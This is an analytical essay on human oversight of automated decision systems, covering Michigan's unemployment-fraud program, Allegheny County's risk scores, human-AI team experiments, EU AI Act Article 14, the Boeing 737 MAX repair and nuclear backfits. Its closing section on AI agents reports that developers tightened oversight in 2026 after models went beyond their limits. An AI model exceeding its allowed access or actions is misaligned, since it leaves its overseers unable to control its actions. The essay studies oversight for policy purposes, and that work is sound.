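From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer program at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency searched for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In about two thirds of the cases the agency later reviewed, the program also made the fraud finding, without an investigator. The agency ended these fully automated findings in August 2015. Its spokesman said in a statement in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case, and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

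Investigators had handled some of the cases even before the change, which allows a rough comparison. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed every fraud penalty that people had not appealed and published the totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
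| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some reports give a wider gap. Associated Press (2017) put the error rate at 93% for the program alone and 44% for cases with some staff involvement. The 93% comes from an early batch in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 85% is fairer to compare with the 44% because both come from the completed review.

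The cases that went to investigators were probably different from the start, so it would be a mistake to conclude that investigators halved the error rate. If both groups had started with 85 of every 100 accusations wrong, investigators would have had to clear at least 73 of the 85 people who had not committed fraud, or 86%, to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. They would have had to clear even more if they also cleared some people who had committed fraud. An agency that was getting so much else wrong is unlikely to have done that well.

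Investigators still got many cases wrong. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement came from averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks. If he claimed benefits for the other eight, he would appear to have committed fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who followed it would have confirmed the mistake even if he checked the arithmetic carefully.

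The agency's final summary, which covers both groups, gives a different main reason. Most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Software that compares wage records can detect an overpayment but provides little evidence of intent, so somebody needs to ask the claimant. The phone call may therefore have been the most useful part of Michigan's retrofit, because it gathered information the program did not have.

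Reversal rates for fraud findings made after August 2015 would show whether the new arrangement worked better. The closest figure in the agency's summary is 41%, the share of cases in which judges reversed or changed its decision in the year to September 2016. This is poor evidence about the new arrangement because it isn't limited to fraud and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

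The program stayed in use. BridgeDetroit reports that staff must now review every accusation of fraud, but the system still flags too many other possible problems, and investigating them can delay a claim. The agency's director told lawmakers that "to some extent, that system shoots us in the foot". A delay is better than a false accusation, but it is still serious for someone with no income.

The correction came late for people accused under the old arrangement. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings in all and was still paying refunds two years after it stopped making findings automatically. A state senator said families had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

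### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with faulty software. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families, calculated from public records, such as those of earlier contact with child welfare. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

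Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros instead of real values. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong.

The workers did well when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest that they were right, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

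When the score was too high, the difference was smaller. Workers sent 66% of all families with the mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those who had the label by mistake. In the formula's terms, they overruled 43% of the wrong labels, but also 34% of all labels. This is not necessarily a bad result, because the score covers only part of what matters, and a worker who has heard the call may have a good reason to overrule a correctly calculated score.

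The workers may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. They had the call itself, could look up the correct history in the county's records, and had made these decisions for years without a score, so they could have decided sensibly while giving the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well, and research on deskilling gives some reason to doubt it. Most of the errors were also small, and the county's results may not hold elsewhere.

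Allegheny County also differed from Michigan in adding software to a decision that experienced people were already making. Most retrofits of this kind instead bring reviewers into a decision that is already automated, and those reviewers may have neither that experience nor a separate source of information.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people, AI, and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, roughly as a reviewer does.

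The technology in those experiments is now dated, because few of them used generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a second analysis that covers 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
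|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than they did together. This is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which is stronger, and picking the winner after a small experiment slightly overstates its performance. The newer result also calls for some caution, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

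In the 2024 analysis, whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the experiments shows this clearly, because its AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
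|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy. In the hotel review task, they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for adding reviewers to an automated system, because they would then help most on tasks that the organisation might have done better to leave to people in the first place. There will probably be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

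These averages don't settle whether a particular system needs a reviewer. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, but a reviewer who makes results slightly worse on average could still be worthwhile if she prevents a few disasters.

Dividing the work between people and software may be better than having people check all of the software's output. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. Michigan could have software match wage records while staff ask claimants what happened.

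Explanations are a less certain remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave them. A convincing explanation can also make bad advice easier to accept. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

### Reviewers and discrimination

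Many laws rely on human reviewers to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's research centre, tested whether reviewers do this. In the study, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a small loan to repay, so each choice had a measurable result. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

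A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw advice from a "fair" model that used neither.

Without a model's advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair model showed no preference for women but still favoured Germans. The generic model favoured men, and professionals who saw its advice did too. They followed it as readily as others followed the fair model, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

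Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were too reluctant to use algorithms and did not show automation bias. The professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the model rated one applicant well above the other. But this conclusion is only partly convincing, because the model's weak but consistent influence on their choices was enough to reverse which sex they favoured. An employer who looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the software would have thought they were deciding independently.

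The experiment ran in 2023 with simple models, and the professionals had only a few facts about each applicant and a few euros at stake. The pressure might well be stronger in a real company. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

Two other laboratory experiments suggest ways to make human decisions fairer. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press account, reports that bias in hiring choices fell by 13% when people first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that non-experts made fairer parole decisions when they saw explanations of how fair the AI's advice was. Both methods are worth trying with professionals,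 but neither experiment is as realistic as the Allegheny data.

### An excuse for using bad software

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He says most research finds that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed software, because promising human review lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. For example, EU data protection law restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives an organisation a reason to add a person whether or not that person improves the decisions.

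The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would do without reviewers. Adding them keeps a bad system in use if the agency would otherwise give up the software, but even a mediocre reviewer may be better than none if it would otherwise run the software unchecked. Michigan's agency ran its program unchecked for almost two years, so it evidently did not need the promise of review to start using it. But adding reviewers let the agency keep a program that still flags too many people.

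Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. Without good evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves on people's decisions, the agency could not use it. This is sensible when the stakes are high, but it could keep bad human decisions in place, since nobody asks for the same evidence about the officials already making them. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants.

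Review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to EDPS, investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was watching. Bainbridge's work on supervising machines gave Uber good reason to expect that some driver would eventually stop watching. A company has less reason to plan for such a lapse if it can blame the driver.

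It still seems fair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had the information, time and authority to correct, with the organisation responsible for the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias.

### What reviewers need

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs access to the relevant information, the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control, which EDPS calls "agency", is the ability to act on one's own judgement. Exhaustion or fear can prevent this. Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. All the examples in the table except Michigan come from EDPS.

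| Condition | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Information | In Michigan, averaged wages hid which weeks a claimant had worked |
| Power to intervene | When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its outside advisers had no power to change how it was applied |
| Self-control | Staff in Polish job centres could overrule software that sorted the unemployed, but they were overworked and some managers discouraged it |
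| Fitting intentions | Staff checking Australia's automated welfare debts had targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy |

A reviewer who has no power to intervene changes nothing, so d and f are both zero. Better information should raise d and lower f. But a reviewer who meets all four conditions can still be worse at the task than the software, as people were with the fake hotel reviews.

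The organisation's intentions matter too. In Michigan, penalties and interest went into a fund that, according to MIRS News Service, had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. An agency with such a fund has less reason to look for its own mistakes, though this doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn such conditions into a framework for planning oversight. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

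- handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits
- error detection, in which they find bad outputs and decide whether to overrule them
- synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone.

They also separate the people who check individual decisions from those who watch the system over time and those who enforce the rules. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, while a developer watches for falling accuracy across many patients and retrains the AI. A compliance officer might order retraining because of what patients report.

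This division would have been useful in Michigan. An investigator could easily miss the problem with averaged wages in a single file, but someone comparing a few hundred successful appeals might have noticed it within months. The framework is a way of assigning such jobs, but its creators have not yet tested whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must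 usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

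Article 14 covers information and the power to intervene fairly well, but it can do little about intentions. Its duty on automation bias may also achieve less than lawmakers hoped, because the generic model in the Commission's experiment changed professionals' choices even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 extends beyond accuracy to fundamental rights, where the correct outcome is often unclear. If a hiring system's supplier and the employer using it define fairness differently, the overseer may not know whose definition to apply. Nobody can then calculate d or f, and it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

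EDPS warns regulators and organisations against twelve assumptions about oversight:

- About the technology: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: that automation doesn't influence people's judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that reviewers have the tools to overrule the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a bad system.
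- About the reviewers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have fitting intentions.

This is a good checklist for anyone planning a retrofit. But EDPS illustrates it mainly with failures, so readers can't tell how often each assumption is wrong. Allegheny County's workers, for instance, did have the authority and information they needed.

### Testing the reviewers

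An organisation can't tell whether its reviewers are helping just from how often they overrule the software. An audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected every error if the software was wrong 5% of the time, but if it was wrong 20% of the time, they could have been overruling it at random and catching one error in twenty.

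Planting cases with known answers is a better test. EDPS describes how airport security projects fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they missed one. An unemployment agency could mix old cases, some with a known error and some without, into an investigator's daily work. The share of planted errors he catches estimates d, and the share of correct decisions he overturns estimates f. This keeps investigators alert without giving them a reason to distrust the software, as making it less reliable would. However, the planted errors must resemble real ones, and the agency must know the right answers. An agency that still believed in averaging wages would have marked wrong answers as correct.

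With those estimates, the organisation can send reviewers only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and marks 500 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. The reviewer from the earlier example would raise the number of errors to 238 by checking every decision, but would cut it to about 73 by checking only the uncertain ones. This works only if most of the software's errors are among the decisions it marks as uncertain, which the organisation can check by having someone investigate a random sample of the other 9,500.

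## What delays or prevents rebuilding

Many of the retrofits described so far came late. Airlines had until the end of 2015 to install a TCAS correction that engineers had developed before the 2002 collision, and Michigan's agency let its program accuse people of fraud for almost two years. Somebody has to notice a fault, decide what to do about it and install the change before a retrofit can work. Several obstacles slow these steps, and people can continue to be harmed in the meantime.

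### Routine

People most readily change a machine, and how they use it, just after it arrives. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted to new technologies. Users explored and modified each technology for a fairly brief period before their work settled into a routine, often with problems still unsolved. Later changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. Their article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, reports that effort to adapt the technology often fell sharply after the first few months of use.

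In the restaurant with the tablets, waiters who had to shout allergy warnings through the hatch would complain in the first week, and the owner might well call the supplier. Six months later, the waiters would be used to shouting, and nobody would think of it as a fault until the cook missed a warning on a busy night.

This pattern is bad for safety in two ways. Some hazards, such as deskilling, develop slowly and may appear only after people have stopped making changes. And the unexpected event that gets people to reconsider may be an accident. Britain's railways, for example, enlarged their TPWS programme after the collision at Ladbroke Grove.

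Three organisations are a small sample, and Orlikowski's later work is more hopeful. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time* summarises her two-year study of a technical services firm that had installed software for sharing work. Change continued through five phases as people found new ways to work, and many of the changes in each phase had not been foreseen earlier. In *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, Orlikowski and Hofman therefore advise managers to expect continual change instead of planning one change and then a return to stability.

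The type of technology may explain much of the difference. Users can often customise office software themselves, while a factory worker usually needs an engineer to alter a machine. But continual adaptation doesn't necessarily improve safety. For example, some Tesla drivers adapted by learning to nudge the steering wheel with a knee.

An organisation can also schedule a review for, say, six months after installation rather than wait for an accident, and invite people who still have the money and authority to change the system.

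### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

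*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later, when the harm was obvious, change was difficult.

The second half of the dilemma is *lock-in*, when changing an arrangement has become much harder than keeping it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect it with the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in. Lock-in arises largely because other things come to depend on the technology. After a few years, the restaurant's tablets may also handle bills and stock, and the newer waiters may never have carried a paper order, so the owner would have to replace much more than the tablets.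 For similar reasons, TPWS has lasted far longer than the railway intended.

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover and undo quickly and cheaply. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. His signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

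Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had said that such predictions are impossible for a new technology. If so, a developer in 1908 could not have known whether monitoring air pollution was worth paying for. Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself, without predicting what will happen to it. Even if so, this doesn't show that the flexibility is worth its price. Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars.

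Croy's argument is stronger, but his point helps anyone buying an automated system today, because research since Bainbridge has made many likely mistakes predictable. Before signing a contract for infusion pumps, a hospital can easily ask whether it could update every pump in a day, whether it could tell which ones it had missed, and whether nurses could manage for a week without the pumps.

A manufacturer that can correct faults cheaply after a sale has less reason to look for them beforehand. Tesla's quick Autopilot update, which left regulators asking how the company had tested it, may be an example. A software update also can't undo injuries that happened before it.

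### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lock-in shaped both the design of the Boeing 737 MAX and its repair. The MAX is a version of the older 737 NG with larger engines mounted higher and farther forward. Boeing designed it to handle like the NG. According to the FAA (2020), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as near a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When the wings meet the air at a steep angle (a high *angle of attack*), MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail so that the nose tends to go down.

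On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had set off MCAS repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to use an interim procedure if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't, while the agency learned more. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, and investigators found signs of the same problem. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March and allowed it to fly again 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

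The interim procedure was quick to introduce, but it relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond in time. Flight recordings show that neither crew could cope with the moving stabiliser along with the failed sensor's other effects. Most later changes made the aircraft less dependent on the pilots' reactions.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | The software compares both sensors and won't use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
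| MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot corrected it | It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots' control column | A limit leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose |
| Crews could not manage the effects of a failed sensor | Eight new or revised procedures, and extra training for every American airline pilot who flies the MAX |
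| An alert that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | The alert works on every MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could move the stabiliser, and pilots would have to react quickly | The flight computers check each other and stop wrong commands |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor | An independent check after sensor repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again |

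The long review was useful because it found faults that had played no known part in the crashes, including the computer fault in the table and some electrical wires that ran closer together than the rules allowed. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the work. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) adds that a separate board, with members from NASA and the US Air Force who had not worked on the original approval, reviewed the changes. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the agency also considered public comments before it settled the crew procedures. This is good evidence that the specific faults were corrected, but it does not measure how much safer the aircraft became, and the FAA was partly judging a design it had approved itself.

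The engines are still in the same place, and the aircraft would not meet the rules without MCAS, so Boeing couldn't remove it. The software relies on two sensors, so it can detect that they disagree but not which one is right. Boeing also kept the hand-operated trim wheels, after tests of whether pilots were strong enough to turn them.

A later dispute concerned the system that alerts the crew to faults. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from approving, from December 2022, any new airliner design whose alerts did not help the crew decide what to deal with first. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for approval when the deadline arrived. Boeing argued that having the same alerts in every MAX was safer for pilots, while relatives of people who had died in the crashes wanted Congress to keep the deadline. Congress lifted it for the MAX in December 2022, but required another check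 on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and speed warnings, including on aircraft already in service.

Boeing's argument was reasonable, because pilots who switch between two sets of alerts could confuse them. But it would also apply to the next version, and it becomes stronger with every aircraft built with the old alerts.

### The cost test for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change to a nuclear plant a *backfit* if it imposes the change through a new or reinterpreted requirement. Backfits include changes to procedures and organisation as well as equipment. eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* normally requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant down to do the work.

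The test doesn't apply when a plant is breaking the rules or its licence, or when the public would otherwise lack "adequate protection". If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must order it, although the plant can usually choose how to comply. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) reports that a federal court rejected the 1985 version of the rule because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider costs. The present version dates from 1988. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of Part 50, the regulations that contain the rule.

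A lot therefore depends on what the NRC considers adequate protection. After the Fukushima accident, the agency ordered some reactors to install more reliable vents for releasing pressure from the containment building. An NRC table of such orders shows that the agency justified this one as necessary for adequate protection. It justified a later order, for vents that would also work in a severe accident, as a substantial improvement worth its cost.

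There is a good case for the rule because too many changes can be dangerous, as NRC officials feared after Three Mile Island. The rule also requires the NRC to consider whether a change would make a plant more complicated to run. But it requires changes to be justified, while existing arrangements can continue without anyone showing that they are worth their risks.

This probably hurts changes to displays, training and procedures the most. A supplier can quote a price for a new display, but the benefit depends on how many mistakes it prevents, and the NRC's analysts had to assume that number in the 1980s. A plant owner can easily dispute an assumed benefit when the cost is certain. Testing such changes in a simulator first would help both the NRC and the owner.

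### Accidents that safeguards make worse

Charles Perrow's objection would remain even if money and permission were available. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no time to think. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake rarely hurts anyone.

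Adding safeguards to such a system can make it worse, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the others. Examples include the protection system that trapped the gas at Moerdijk and MCAS, which was added to make an aircraft handle properly. Perrow also thought these systems make contradictory demands on organisations, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly. He concluded that people should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of trying to repair them.

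The main reply came from research on *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied several of these, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, officers usually give orders through the normal ranks. When trouble develops, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The same organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others, which Perrow had thought very difficult. The researchers also emphasised constant training, backups and the reporting of mistakes.

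This research shows that organisation matters, but it doesn't show that any organisation could copy the result. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and luck may have contributed to some of those records. When the political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation, he found a series of close calls.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many famous disasters were foreseeable, and that people knew about the hazards but did not act on them for organisational, political and economic reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Kroll and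 colleagues also say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS, and that Boeing relied on the system's record in a military aircraft where it worked differently.

If they are right, better organisations could have prevented many accidents that look inevitable. Prevention seems easier in hindsight than it was, though, because engineers also raise many concerns that come to nothing. Three Mile Island supports both sides. The interaction between the stuck valve and the water level confused a capable crew, as Perrow would expect, but the NRC already had a report of nearly the same event at Davis-Besse.

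Perrow and his critics are also partly answering different questions. An accident that happens once in 10,000 years will still happen eventually, but most people would be glad if it used to happen once in 100 years. Perrow's argument is more useful as advice on which retrofit to choose. For example, the hospital that buys only one strength of painkiller removes an interaction, whereas another alarm on the pump would add one.

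### Who can order the change

The person who notices a fault often can't correct it. A nurse may see that the new painkiller bags don't match the pump's settings. Her hospital can change the labels, staffing and procedures, but only the manufacturer can change the software. A regulator may be able to order a recall but may never hear about mistakes that hurt nobody.

Each organization is likely to make the change within its own power, even when a different change would work better. This may be why the first official response to the Lion Air crash was a procedure. The FAA could order a procedure within days, but it depended on Boeing for new software.

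The parties also don't share the costs and benefits of rebuilding equally. A hospital that hires another nurse to watch for a software fault pays her every year. The manufacturer pays nothing, though it could correct the fault once for all its customers. When the parties disagree, the machine usually stays in use unchanged. Britain's train operators, for instance, could keep the old TPWS panel on existing trains.

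A regulator with the power to stop a machine can give its manufacturer and operators a reason to rebuild quickly, because they lose money every month it is stopped. The threat of a stop may be enough, as it seems to have been with Tesla's Autopilot recall. But some machines can't all be stopped at once. A hospital can't switch off every infusion pump while it waits for an update, because patients need the drugs.

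Several regulators may also have authority over the same machine. The FAA could approve the repaired 737 MAX and order changes to American aircraft, but each country decided when the aircraft on its own register could fly again. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, reviewed the design itself and summarised its review in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Separate decisions can keep aircraft grounded longer in some countries than in others. But after one regulator has approved a faulty design, it is worth having another check the repair.

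### What a delay costs

If the rate of harm stays constant until the repair is complete, the cost of a delay is easy to calculate:

expected losses before repair = losses per year × years to detect, decide and install

Suppose 12 patients a year receive an overdose at a hospital because its pumps have an outdated list of drug concentrations. The staff take six months to notice the pattern. The hospital and the manufacturer take a year to agree on a software update, and technicians need another 18 months to install it. Over those three years, the hospital should expect 36 overdoses. If the technicians update the pumps at a steady rate, the number falls to about 27, because some pumps are fixed early. The table compares a few ways to reduce the 36, without adjusting for this.

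| What the hospital does | Expected overdoses |
|---|---|
| Follows the original timetable | 36 |
| Decides in one month instead of a year | 25 |
| Keeps the original timetable, but has nurses check each label as soon as it notices the pattern, which prevents half of the overdoses | 21 |
| Stops using the stronger bags as soon as it notices the pattern | 6 |

An imperfect interim measure can thus prevent more harm than a much faster decision.

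Suppose that one overdose in 600 is fatal and the patients recover fully from the others. The hospital should then expect 0.06 deaths over the three years. A manager who found this number reassuring would be wrong to keep to the original timetable because of it alone.

An expected 0.06 deaths means about a 6% chance that at least one patient will die before the repair. The update will not help a patient who has died, but the hospital can still treat, compensate and apologise to patients who are harmed but survive. Adding deaths and extra nights in hospital into one total hides this difference.

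The hospital's own experience will probably be reassuring as well, since there is a 94% chance of no deaths in the three years. But if a hundred hospitals have the same problem, they should expect six deaths between them, and at least one patient will almost certainly die. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for a serious risk that looks negligible to each hospital.

The calculation also depends on how likely an accident is, which people may not know until it is too late. Frequent overdoses would show the hospital that something was wrong, but the first sign of a rare and fatal fault may be a death. If a single accident could destroy the whole plant, the first one may leave nothing to repair.

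When losses are irreversible, it is better to estimate the chance that even one will occur before the repair is finished, and then ask whether people can stop using the machine until then. The FAA eventually did this when it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing and the airlines a great deal of money but put no passengers at risk. Airlines had earlier kept flying the aircraft for four months with only a revised procedure, and 157 people died during that time.

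## Rebuilding oversight of AI agents and general-purpose models

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because airlines knew where each aircraft was, and no aircraft could take off by itself. AI agents are harder to stop in time. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out through software tools. It often runs for hours without anyone watching, and its developer may replace the model within months. Developers can still withdraw an agent, restrict what it can access and change who checks its work. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such changes in 2026, after their models went beyond their limits. The companies described the changes in detail but published few numbers on whether the changes worked.

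### The case for looking beyond the model

Kroll and colleagues define an AI system as everything involved in putting a model to use, including the data, the interface, the people who approve it and the incentives they work under. By this definition, a benchmark score describes only one component. A good score is necessary but doesn't establish that the system is safe.

One example is software that chose which American patients should receive extra care, using their medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on treatment for the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed this, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

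Kroll and colleagues therefore want companies to have senior safety staff, reward persistent critics and examine their own near misses. They reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, especially from future inventions, because such questions distract from how harm arises in systems people already use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread over decades and remain a tool that people can control. They propose mostly familiar controls, such as giving software only the permissions it needs, building in automatic cut-offs and auditing what it does. They also doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A persuasive email could be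 an advertisement or a fraud, and the recipient's email filter may be better able to detect fraud than the model that wrote the email.

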